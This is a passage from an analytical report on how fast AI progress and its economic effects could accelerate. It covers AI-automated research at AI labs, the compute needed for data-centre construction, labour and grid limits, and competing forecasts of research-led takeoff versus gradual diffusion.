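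| Merged code per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times as many lines in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Research decisions, compared with Anthropic's researchers | Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, against 50% for 2025 models | Anthropic |
| Productivity gain reported by Anthropic's staff | About 4 times | Anthropic's survey |
| Productivity gain reported by technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | METR's survey |
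| Working time of OpenAI's agents | 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work, August 2026 | OpenAI |

Claude "leads" a piece of work when it completes the work with only high-level human supervision. The share of Anthropic's research work that Claude led rose very fast, from 1% to 26% in five months, but people still led about three-quarters of it in August. The measure does not show whether the work Claude leads is the work that matters most. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that the company was delegating more and more AI development to AI, but that AI could not yet fully develop its own successor and that this outcome was not inevitable.

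In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The word "intern" is fair, because over the preceding six months more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. People also still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

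Faster coding at Anthropic has made human code review the next constraint on research, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law. If writing code takes half of a project's time and becomes instant, the project still takes half as long as before, and further improvements in coding can't shorten it.

A fourfold gain in staff productivity does not make AI progress four times as fast. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain of roughly 40-fold, about ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate and gives a guess of about fivefold. It puts the AI Futures Project's figure at around eightfold.

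Much of this disagreement could come from different views about how easily research labour can substitute for computing. If researchers account for a third of the cost of research, doubling the rate of progress takes 8 times as much labour at an elasticity of substitution of 1, and about 31 times as much at 0.7. But a fourfold increase in labour speeds up progress by similar amounts in both cases, about 1.6 times at an elasticity of 1 and 1.5 times at 0.7. Today's productivity gains are therefore too small to show which elasticity is right, and the difference will start to matter when the gains are much larger.

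The fourfold figure is doubtful because it rests on a survey of employees' impressions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined a risk report by Anthropic, cites earlier research showing that such surveys rarely give well-calibrated answers. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI automated all of it.

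Few independent tests have had AI carry out whole research projects, and the results are mixed. One automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports a harder test, in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and newer models have come out since. Still, they fit the pattern in OpenAI's records, where agents build well but people still decide what is worth building.

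### Is the loop strong enough to feed itself?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI progress could already accelerate on its own, with no growth in staff or computing. They treat the loop as a chain of three links and multiply their strengths:

return to research effort × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

They put the first link at about 1, because algorithms and research effort have both been growing roughly threefold a year. The third is about 6.5 when they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the product to exceed 1, the middle link must be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

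Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when coding agents were new. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, it rose about 9% per point. A rise of 15% per point would have required productivity to grow more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high, and a twofold rise, the top of METR's range, would mean only about 4% per point. They conclude that the loop has been too weak to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

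With the return to research that Chan and colleagues use, about 1.4, the threshold falls to 11%, not far above the estimated 9%. The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each point would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. So the estimate is decent evidence about the period as a whole but weak evidence about the most recent models.

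Passing the threshold might also speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI can improve just one of them. Making that process 100 times cheaper nearly halves the total cost, but further improvements save little because the other process now accounts for almost all of the remaining cost.

A spurt or a longer acceleration could also stay confined to one kind of ability. The loop needs AI that is good at improving algorithms, a narrow skill whose results a computer can often check, but not AI that can judge a legal strategy or thread a cable through a wall. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in such narrow skills is more likely in the near term than one across the board. It might bring rapid results in mathematics and software while progress elsewhere stayed slow. They also describe how the acceleration could spread,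 if a narrow system discovered a method for learning from very few examples and that method then improved all its other abilities.

The argument that broad automation will come first assumes that research needs skills AI acquires late. This premise has weakened more than the others. It still holds for medicine, but AI research requires no dexterity, and agents now do long stretches of it under supervision. AI companies also began using agents for their own work early, so Epoch AI's forecast that a broad range of ordinary jobs would be automated first looks less safe than it did in 2025. The claim that unautomated tasks limit the gains has held up better, since coding has become many times faster but no company has shown that its overall progress has doubled. Computing power is the least certain of these limits, and the argument against a software-only explosion depends on it more now that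 agents are closing the gap in skills.

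## Do builders and power limit how fast AI can grow?

A company can copy a better algorithm to all its computers in a day, but a new data centre takes much longer, because people have to clear the land, put up steel, bring in electricity and lay cooling pipes before any chips can run. If AI research needs ever more compute, it can speed up only as fast as this construction allows, and construction requires manual skills that robots still lack.

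Engineers describe the size of a data centre by the electricity it can draw. One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of server capacity typically costs $44 billion. Chips and other computing hardware account for $30 billion of that, and land, buildings, cooling, power equipment and labour account for the other $14 billion.

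Builders have kept up with demand for compute so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record for computing capacity has grown faster, doubling every seven months, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a similar earlier pace, with the performance of the leading systems doubling every nine months.

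### From empty land to working chips

The best-documented site is OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. The developer Crusoe is building it, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The campus has eight buildings, each with 103 MW of computing equipment. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* uses satellite images, filings and company statements to date the construction. The table adds details from filings with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation; from Cleanview, which tracks energy projects; and from ACP, a construction trade publisher that interviewed the electrical contractor Rosendin.

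| Stage | What happened at Abilene | Main trades |
|---|---|---|
| Design and permits | Contractors teamed up five months before starting work in July 2024; the city issued permits quickly | Engineers and planners |
| Clearing the land | Began 31 May 2024 | Equipment operators |
| Shell | First one finished in December 2024; a filing for a later one allows a year and $292 million | Ironworkers, concrete workers, crane operators |
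| Grid connection | A 200 MW substation already stood there; a 1 GW one looked complete in July 2026 | Line workers, electricians |
| On-site gas plant | 13 months from clearing land to 360 MW | Pipefitters, electricians, turbine technicians |
| Interior, including data halls | A filing for one building allows a year and $384 million | Electricians, pipefitters, cooling technicians |
| Chips and testing | First racks arrived in June 2025; the first building was fully running by late September | Computer and electrical technicians |

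These stages would take well over two years if done one after another, but crews overlapped them, and the first building was running about 16 months after land clearing began. The filings for the shell of Building 3 and the interior of Building 4 both run from 21 March 2025 to 21 March 2026, and Building 4 had its roof by September 2025. The site also had a head start because a substation, which lowers the voltage of electricity from the grid, had been there since 2022. After an expansion in 2024, the substation could supply the first two buildings. The other six needed a much larger substation or power from the gas plant.

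A building that looks finished may still be months from use. Technicians have to install the racks, connect the network, and check that cooling and backup power take over when something fails. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in March 2026, but Epoch AI estimates that they started running in late May. Without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation. It expects the first building at another Texas campus to open in August 2027, two years after clearing began. That estimate adds six months to the official completion date.

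Epoch AI estimates that Abilene's last two buildings opened around 1 November 2026, bringing the campus to 824 MW of computing equipment at a cost of about $31 billion. w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* had reported an expected completion date of mid-2026, so the project finished roughly four months late after 29 months of work. Microsoft's Fairwater project may have slipped further. In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast that it would be fully operational by September 2027. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Epoch AI now expects the Wisconsin campus of that name to be complete in the second quarter of 2028, though Microsoft may also have changed its plans in between.

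Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's SpaceXAI runs in Memphis, Tennessee, went up faster. Land clearing began at the end of February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. By October the site had 239 MW of computing equipment, and by June 2026 it had 946 MW. Epoch AI later put it at 1,246 MW, the largest of the 99 AI data centres it tracks.

SpaceXAI saved time by starting from an existing building, adding batteries, and placing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP and two environmental law groups sued, alleging that the company was running turbines without permits. When the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut them down, the company replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them, Cleanview reports. A company can build a gigawatt of data centre capacity in well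 under two years if it brings its own power plant, but it then depends on regulators and courts letting the plant run.

### How many workers does a gigawatt take?

According to Crusoe, 7,000 electricians, construction workers and other tradespeople came to the Abilene site every day. The campus will draw 1.2 GW, including cooling, which works out to about 5,800 workers per gigawatt. Rosendin, an electrical contractor, had about 1,800 craft workers there at its peak, or 1,500 per gigawatt. That figure excludes workers from any other electrical contractors and the factory workers who prefabricated much of the equipment.

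The number of workers needed looks manageable compared with the national workforce. The five largest campuses that Epoch AI tracks should reach about 9.1 GW of computing equipment by 2028, or roughly 12 GW with cooling. Even if all five reached peak staffing at once, they would need about 70,000 workers, including 18,000 for the electrical work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts roughly 800,000 electricians in the United States, so the electrical work would take about 2% of them.

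The 99 data centres that Epoch AI tracks, most of them American, have a combined capacity of 20.4 GW including cooling. If the workforce at Abilene averaged half its peak over the 29 months, each gigawatt took about 7,000 worker-years, of which 1,800 were electrical. At that rate, doubling the 20.4 GW in a year would take about 37,000 electrical workers, or 4.6% of American electricians. The next doubling would take 9% and the one after that 18%, not counting the electricians who build power stations, transmission lines and chip factories. On these assumptions, labour is not yet a national limit but would become one within about three years if capacity kept doubling annually.

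The supply of builders already limits AI growth locally. Texas has about 71,000 electricians for all its homes, offices and factories, according to Tom's Hardware. Rosendin alone expects to employ more than 4,000 craft workers on its West Texas sites, and has brought in people from 37 states.

### Are electricians running out?

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC), an American trade association, which forecasts that the construction industry will need 349,000 additional workers in 2026 and 456,000 in 2027. These figures are not counts of vacancies. According to Mile High CRE's *Construction Industry Must Attract 349,000 Workers in 2026*, ABC converts expected growth in construction spending into jobs, using the past relationship between the two.

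ABC's estimate of how many new workers construction needs has fallen during the data-centre boom. It was more than half a million in both 2023 and 2024 and 439,000 in 2025, according to Construction Dive's *Construction’s new worker demand drops to 350,000 in 2026*. Construction employment grew by only 14,000 in 2025, AI Home Building reports, yet data-centre construction continued that year. Abilene opened its first two buildings, and Colossus 2 reached 239 MW within eight months of the start of land clearing. If the industry had been unable to work without those 439,000 people, data-centre construction should have stalled.

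Weakness elsewhere in construction has probably helped data centres hire workers. ABC expects construction spending to grow in 2027 for the first time in years. If that happens, hiring will become harder.

Data centres have also outbid other employers for workers. Construction Owners reports that Scotty Wristen, an electrical contractor in Abilene, paid around $20 an hour, while data-centre projects offered about $35 plus overtime and living expenses. By late November, Wristen was saying that the projects paid at least three times what he did and that one local company had lost 42 workers in a day, according to a CNBC report summarised in IT之家's *美国 AI 巨头争抢熟练建筑工*. Tom's Hardware reports that new homes in Texas now take two months longer to finish.

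The national premium is smaller. Scripps News' *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* cites the hiring platform Skillit, which finds that data-centre jobs pay about 32% more than other construction work. In a 2026 survey by the Associated General Contractors of America, another trade group, 58% of firms said data centres were increasing competition for workers, and 36% said data centres made openings harder to fill. Contractors also blamed immigration enforcement.

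Technology companies can afford to keep bidding for builders. At Abilene, the shell and interior of one building cost about $676 million according to state filings, while Epoch AI puts the cost of a building, including chips, at $3.9 billion. If half of the $676 million went on labour, doubling wages would add less than 9% to the total. A home builder who doubled wages would lose most of his customers. In AIM Research's *Crusoe Begins Phase Two of $15 Billion AI Data Center Buildout*, Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, called labour "the biggest expense". That can only be true of the building itself, since the chips cost far more.

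High wages move electricians between sites within weeks but add new ones slowly, because an apprentice takes four to five years to qualify. About 20,000 American electricians leave the trade each year. Deloitte estimates that skilled construction workers in general take 18 to 24 months to train, and notes that more than half of the workers ABC wants for 2027 would replace retirees.

Companies are paying for shorter courses. Meta is funding a $115 million training programme with ABC. Its pilot in Houston, which began on 2 November 2026, trains about 20 people at a time for five weeks, according to BIC Magazine's *Powering the digital future*. Five weeks can prepare someone to carry conduit and work safely, but not to wire a substation. Boyd Worsham, head of the National Center for Construction Education and Research, worries even about the easier jobs. He says in AJC's *Data center build-out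 creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms* (2026) that data centre projects are overwhelming for someone with 45 years in the industry, and that employers are sending people to them who have never been on a building site.

### Chips, power and permission

People in the industry disagree about whether labour is the tightest limit. Fortune (2026) reports that Sander van't Noordende, who runs the recruitment company Randstad, names the shortage of skilled workers, though his company earns its money by finding them. ProLift, a firm that moves heavy equipment, argues in Boston 25 News' *Tech companies need more data centers* that the main problem has shifted from chips to industrial supplies and the grid. *The next data center bottleneck isn't power. It's public support* (Thompson, 2026) gives an executive recruiter's answer in its title.

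Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, finds no single obstacle strong enough to stop exponential growth before 2030. It lists a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

Chips depend on long supply chains of their own. AI chips need stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data fast enough to keep them busy, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in large volumes. In October 2025 SK Hynix said customers had already claimed all the memory it would make in 2026. New memory factories take years to build, and they compete with data centres for some of the same electricians and pipefitters. A memory shortage would leave buildings without chips, whereas at Abilene and Colossus 2 deliveries seem to have kept pace with construction.

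Power equipment can take longer to arrive than a building takes to finish. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in mid-2025 that a large power transformer took about two and a half years from order to delivery. Gas turbines helped Crusoe avoid waiting for the grid. It ordered 10 from GE Vernova in December 2024 and another 19 six months later. The model it chose is small and derived from an aircraft engine. Thirteen months after the first order, Crusoe had 360 MW, enough for two buildings and their cooling. The complete gas plant would supply nearly 1.2 GW.

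The grid limits where companies can build as well as how fast. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 GW would be about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90% of Britain's. The United States and China can absorb 30 GW more easily, and within the United States companies favour states such as Texas, which has plenty of natural gas and fewer regulations.

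In 2026 Texas became a less reliable place to build data centres. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres waiting for a grid connection. The same day ERCOT, which runs the state's grid, stopped its first joint study of large new users and stopped approving the start-up of data centres of 75 MW or more. On 21 September Abbott also halted environmental permits.

Texas resumed the permits in mid-November. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* explains that only the halt on permits had ended, though some news reports said the state had lifted its freeze. As of 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had resumed approvals, and its reports to the state's utility regulator were not due until 10 December. Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals on hold until the legislature passed new laws, according to La Nación's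 *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

The pause is holding up less than the size of the queue suggests. In August the queue contained more than 1,800 requests totaling 474 GW, while the Texas grid has never had to supply much more than 90 GW at once. Developers can file several requests for the same project, or file before they have money or customers. When ERCOT sorted the projects in September, it conditionally placed 66 GW in its top tier and excluded 302 GW from the study. Even 66 GW is more than three times the total capacity of the 99 sites Epoch AI tracks. The pause did not visibly slow Abilene, which already had its own gas plant and a new substation. On 10 September, five weeks into the pause, Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer, two more than Epoch AI had counted as running in late July.

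Opposition to data centres has spread well beyond Texas. New York has banned new ones above 50 MW for a year, and Amazon dropped plans for four in Northern Virginia after protests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*. Epoch AI reports that Lordstown, Ohio, the site of one of OpenAI's planned data centres, has banned further ones. Voters in the November midterms strongly backed measures to restrict data centres, according to IT之家.

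Financing was not the immediate obstacle in Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic. But Epoch AI also found that the capital spending of five large technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep increasing it. According to ProLift, financing and the time needed to get power both helped end the plan to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2 GW. ProLift also says that 30% to 50% of the 16 GW due to open in the United States faces severe delay or cancellation, but this claim is second-hand and does not separate delays from cancellations.

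Of these limits, permission and grid access look the tightest by late 2026. A company that needs electricians can offer more money and have them on site within weeks, but it cannot pay a regulator to end a pause. Companies' choices support this. They buy their own turbines, despite the expense and lawsuits, because waiting for the grid would cost them more. This ranking could change quickly if Texas reopens its queue in the new year while construction spending recovers, since many projects would then start hiring at once.

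### How much would slower building cost?

Suppose every data centre took twice as long to build, 32 months instead of 16. The effect on compute depends on why.

Epoch AI expects the total compute of installed AI chips to keep growing 2.3-fold a year and AI's electricity demand to grow 1.6-fold. Compute per unit of electricity would therefore grow about 1.44-fold a year (2.3 / 1.6). If construction slows, this improvement continues as long as companies can put newer chips into their existing buildings.

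If the delay comes from paperwork or slow deliveries, companies can start more projects at once. Each site then opens 16 months later than planned, but growth resumes at its old rate. From then on, power is lower than it would have been by a factor of 1.6^(16/12), or about 1.9.

If the delay comes from a shortage of workers, starting more projects doesn't help, because the same crews can finish only half as much each year. Power then grows by 30% a year instead of 60%, and compute grows about 1.87-fold (1.3 × 1.44).

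| Scenario | Compute after 4 years | Compute after 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 28 times today's | 780 times |
| Sites open 16 months late, growth then resumes | 15 times | 420 times |
| Crews add half as much power each year | 12 times | 150 times |

Late openings would set compute back by about nine months, and that delay would not grow. A shortage of workers would set it back by a year after four years and by two years after eight, but compute would still grow about three-quarters as fast as before. The loss would be larger if older buildings could not cool newer chips, since the chips would have to wait for new buildings too.

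The biggest training runs could avoid the slowdown for a while. Epoch AI expects their compute to grow four- to fivefold a year, much faster than total compute, and estimates that a leading run uses only about 2.5% of installed chips. A company can increase that share by taking chips away from customers, or spread one run over several sites. Both options have limits, and taking chips from customers also reduces the payments that help finance the next data centre.

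### Does slow building mean a slow takeoff?

Construction limits how many chips companies can add, but it doesn't affect the chips they already have. Abilene alone has the computing power of about a million H100s, and by Erdil's estimate each of those matches the raw processing power of one brain. If better software were enough to accelerate AI research, companies would not need to build anything first. In the previous section's example, which used average estimates of how research effort pays off, progress became ten times as fast within about 17 months. A data centre started at the beginning of that period would open near its end, too late to contribute much to the speedup.

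The opposite follows if researchers need ever larger experiments to find better algorithms. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* describes some evidence that algorithmic progress relies on growing compute, but calls this a key uncertainty and accepts that AI could improve faster than forecast if compute is not the limit. Slow construction is therefore a strong argument against a sudden takeoff only if you already believe that ideas and experiments are poor substitutes for each other. Given that belief, the 16-month build time shows how long a shortage of compute would last.

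Builders may also get faster. Rosendin made 60% of the electrical infrastructure for its West Texas projects at a subsidiary's factory, which greatly reduced the labour needed on site. Its president, Justin Tinoco, says the contractors worked three or four times faster than anyone else in the market. SynMax, which sells data on construction, finds that the median data centre takes five months less to build than older planning models assume, and that the largest campuses no longer take longer to build than medium-sized ones. It credits factory-made power units, precast concrete and temporary power supplies.

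Prefabrication still takes people, but a factory worker who wires the same panel fifty times needs less training than an electrician who has to adapt to each building. The factory worker lives at home instead of in a camp in West Texas. Wiring panels is also the kind of job that robots could take over first, since every panel is the same and arrives in the same position.

Robots are closer to assembling a data centre's computers than to constructing its buildings. Flexiv's robotic arms already plug in memory cards at a Shanghai factory, and the company has shown them fitting cooling fans. In a demonstration at Shanghai's industrial fair in September 2026, AgiBot's Genie G2 robot inserted optical modules to within millimetres, according to City News Service. These modules connect data-centre equipment by fibre-optic cable. A robot's performance can improve quickly once it has a fixed task.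 At a headlight factory, engineers from JAKA Robotics cut the time a robotic arm took to handle each box from 105 seconds to 28 in a month.

Most construction robots on sale do one repetitive job. Hilti's Jaibot drills holes in ceilings, and a machine from Dusty Robotics prints the floor plan onto the concrete so that workers know where the walls go. Both start from a digital plan and work on a flat surface. They save hours of tiring work, but an electrician still has to pull the cable through the building and connect it. Tinoco credits the speed at Abilene to early design work, prefabrication, equipment that arrived before the electricians needed it, and quick permits from the city, and does not mention robots.

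## Will AI's effects come in a research-driven burst or spread gradually?

Forecasters disagree about what AI will change first, even when they agree about how long a data centre takes to build. *AI 2027* describes a research-led takeoff. Erdil and Barnett expect an explosion of automation across the economy. Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", meaning it will spread over decades, as electricity did.

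| | Research-led takeoff | General automation explosion | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Order of events** | AI research, then superhuman designers, then robots and factories, then most jobs | Ordinary jobs in many industries, then science | New models, then products, then new habits, then new rules and organisations |
| **What drives growth** | Better algorithms, and later robots that build robots | Machines doing ordinary work, with the proceeds paying for more machines | Firms reorganising themselves around AI |
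| **What the public sees first** | Trouble for junior programmers, then a sudden flood of new products | Repeated waves of job loss | Many people trying AI, and jobs changing slowly |
| **Eventual growth** | A robot economy that doubles in a year or less | Perhaps ten times today's rate or more | No forecast of an explosion |

The accounts start out alike. In late 2026 in the *AI 2027* scenario, the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil, while people who can manage teams of AI systems earn a great deal. Trouble for junior programmers would therefore fit both accounts, but later events would distinguish them. From January 2027, the fictional company keeps its best model for its own research, and government officials learn of it months before the public does. In July the company sells a cheaper version of a later model, and employers almost stop hiring new programmers. But people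 outside computing lose their jobs in large numbers only in 2028, after AI has surpassed every human researcher. Erdil and Barnett expect those losses to come before any leap in science.

### Could robots build robots?

Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that AI passes the human level in mid-2027, becomes far more capable than people by early 2028, and automates most of the economy by about 2029. The last step needs robots and factories. In *AI 2027*, the United States and China set up special economic zones where they waive most regulations. AI systems plan the factories and guide human builders through every step, using smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, and by the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. The scenario passes the top of Denain and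 Rivière's range for the end of 2030 two years early, which is possible only because it assumes superhuman planners.

The research organisation Forethought calls this phase the industrial explosion. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, the researcher Damon Binder estimates its speed from input-output tables, which record how much steel, electricity and other goods each industry buys to make its products. He concludes that if labour were free, an economy that reproduced itself would double about once a year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

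A simplified calculation shows why that figure is not absurd. Suppose it takes $2 worth of factories and machines to produce $1 of output a year, and ignore wear. An economy that invests a fifth of its output in new factories and machines then grows 10% a year and doubles in about seven years. If it invests all its output, it grows 50% a year and doubles in less than two. If robots also work nights and weekends, doubling the output of every machine, the economy doubles each year. The speed therefore depends on how much consumption people give up as well as on the robots. Binder argues that choosing slow growth would be unstable, because a country that did so would fall behind its rivals.

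*AI 2027* gets a similar figure by looking at a car factory. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year. If the plant weighs as much per square foot as the Empire State Building, it weighs about 600,000 tons, so it produces its own weight in cars in about five months. But the plant buys its steel, glass and chips from other companies, and a robot economy would have to reproduce their mines and mills too. Binder's tables include those suppliers, so his estimate is better.

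Later growth could be faster still. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill describe three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots without human workers, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom. They also discuss the argument that the economy could double every week. Twenty weekly doublings would multiply output about a millionfold, so shortages of natural resources would have to end this growth within months.

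All these figures concern growth after robots can do every job in a factory. Today's robots still have trouble loading a dishwasher, and the figures provide no evidence about when robots will reach that point.

### Two kinds of gradual change

In both Erdil and Barnett's account and Narayanan and Kapoor's, AI spreads widely through ordinary work, but the two differ sharply on where that leads. The categories of invention in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) help show how. Some inventions, such as the light bulb, raise output per hour while people are adopting them, and then growth returns to its old rate. Others have longer-lasting effects. The dynamo, which generates electricity, led to many further inventions, and the microscope improved research itself. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison puts AI with the dynamo, while *AI 2027* treats it as an extreme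 version of the microscope.

Erdil and Barnett's argument requires AI to replace workers almost everywhere, which neither invention did. Epoch AI puts the labour elasticity of output in the United States at about 0.6, meaning that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%. If machines and buildings account for the other 0.4, doubling them while the number of workers stays the same multiplies output by only 2^0.4, or about 1.3. Each further doubling takes more investment but raises output by the same proportion, so growth from machines alone slows down. If AI and robots can do the workers' jobs, the economy can also expand its workforce by building more of them. Doubling both inputs doubles output, and Epoch AI expects slightly more than that because larger economies learn more from experience. Growth then speeds up because a shortage of people no longer limits the gains from reinvesting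 output.

If world economic growth rose tenfold from 3% to 30% a year, the economy would double in a little over two and a half years. That is slower than Binder's estimate but far faster than any growth in the electrical age. Such growth would also require nearly complete automation, because tasks that only people can do would otherwise limit it. While many of those tasks remain, Erdil and Barnett's forecast for the next few years looks much like Narayanan and Kapoor's, but with more job losses.

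### What took factories so long to use electricity?

Historians most often compare AI to the electric motor. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. Owners stacked the floors to keep the shafts short, and the buildings had to be strong enough to hold the shafts up. Many of the first factories to buy electric motors used them to turn the same shafts, which saved little. The big savings came when each machine got its own motor. Factories could then spread over one storey, arrange machines in the order of the work, and repair one section while the others kept running.

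David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used the history of factory electrification to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity. Buteau recounts in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* that electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. The motors took about forty years to come into wide use. Manufacturing productivity growth then rose by about five percentage points in the 1920s, and David linked roughly half of that rise to the new motors.

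Engineers had understood the potential by 1900. The delay came largely because owners did not want to scrap steam plants that still worked. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's paper, the best electric factories appeared first in industries where demand was booming, such as tobacco and transport equipment, because those industries were building new plants anyway. The gains from steam had also been slow to arrive. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that they came only after 1830, more than half a century after James Watt improved the engine.

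Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, divide the path from invention to effect into four stages: better models, useful products, people learning to use them, and organisations and laws changing. Each stage has its own speed limit. Better algorithms speed up only the first, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if AI learns to improve itself. Air traffic control shows how long the last stage can take, since it still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They also find that AI usually speeds up steps that were not holding the work back, and that in law, faster work can just lead both sides to produce more of it.

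The analogy has weak points. A company can start using a new model the day its developer releases it, without new wiring or buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but reply that deployment, which makes a technology available, is only one step in diffusion. A stronger objection is that an agent able to work like a remote employee, reading the same files and using the same software, would not need the office redesigned around it, and might do any redesigning itself. The evidence so far is mixed. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the gains came mostly in new code, much as motors helped new factories first. But the company changed its review process within months, while a factory owner would have needed years to make a similar change.

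### How fast is AI spreading?

Measured by the share of people using it, AI is spreading very fast. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that about 53% of people were using generative AI within three years of its mass-market launch, a faster start than the personal computer or the internet. In the United States the share reached 62% in May 2026, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies*. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* also concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most earlier technologies, but notes that new technologies have generally been spreading faster over time.

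Narayanan and Kapoor object that such figures count people who have tried a tool and are a poor measure of how much they use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added its first "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. In his slides for a World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan put the share of work hours that involved generative AI at 0.5% to 3.5%. All these numbers are at least a year old, and since then, agents that work alone for hours have made hours of human use a poorer guide to how much AI is used.

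Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. In the Census Bureau's survey, about 18% of American firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). If that pace of half a percentage point a month continued, half of all firms would be using AI by early 2031, a little over eight years after ChatGPT appeared. That would be much faster than electrification, but the comparison overstates AI's lead, because a firm can count as a user if one employee drafts emails with a chatbot, while the factory figures measure how much of the power came from motors. The pace fits Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that 2027 will look "pretty much like" 2025. Adoption would have to speed up sharply for AI to automate most of the economy by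 2029.

Large companies are further along, but they report little effect on profit. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Narayanan and Kapoor expected this gap between use and benefit. It is weaker evidence against the other two accounts, since neither depends on today's tools making ordinary firms much more profitable. The 37% figure also counts companies, not the size of their gains, so it would not show whether those that already benefited were now benefiting more.

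Revenue is growing far faster than adoption. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News (2026), and reportedly reached $70 billion in September 2026. Reuters (2026), citing an unnamed source, put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion at the end of July. If both reports are right, the two companies together earn about 0.1% of world output. Erdil and Barnett's account requires revenue at that level, growing about threefold a year, and such growth is awkward for anyone who expects decades of slow change. Epoch AI expects most of the money to come from work unrelated to research, so it would be useful to know how much comes from customers outside the software industry, but neither company's headline figure shows this.

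Some of AI's benefit never appears as revenue. Stanford HAI reports that, by early 2026, generative AI was worth an estimated $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they paid for it.

### Are young workers losing out to AI?

The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen have found the clearest sign of harm to workers. In August 2026 they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, up from 13% in their first version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). The title of the update begins "No Widespread Displacement". These results fit each of the three accounts in part. *AI 2027* predicted trouble for junior programmers at about this time. Erdil and Barnett can read the gap as the start of a first wave, though they expect much larger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the lack of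 losses among other workers.

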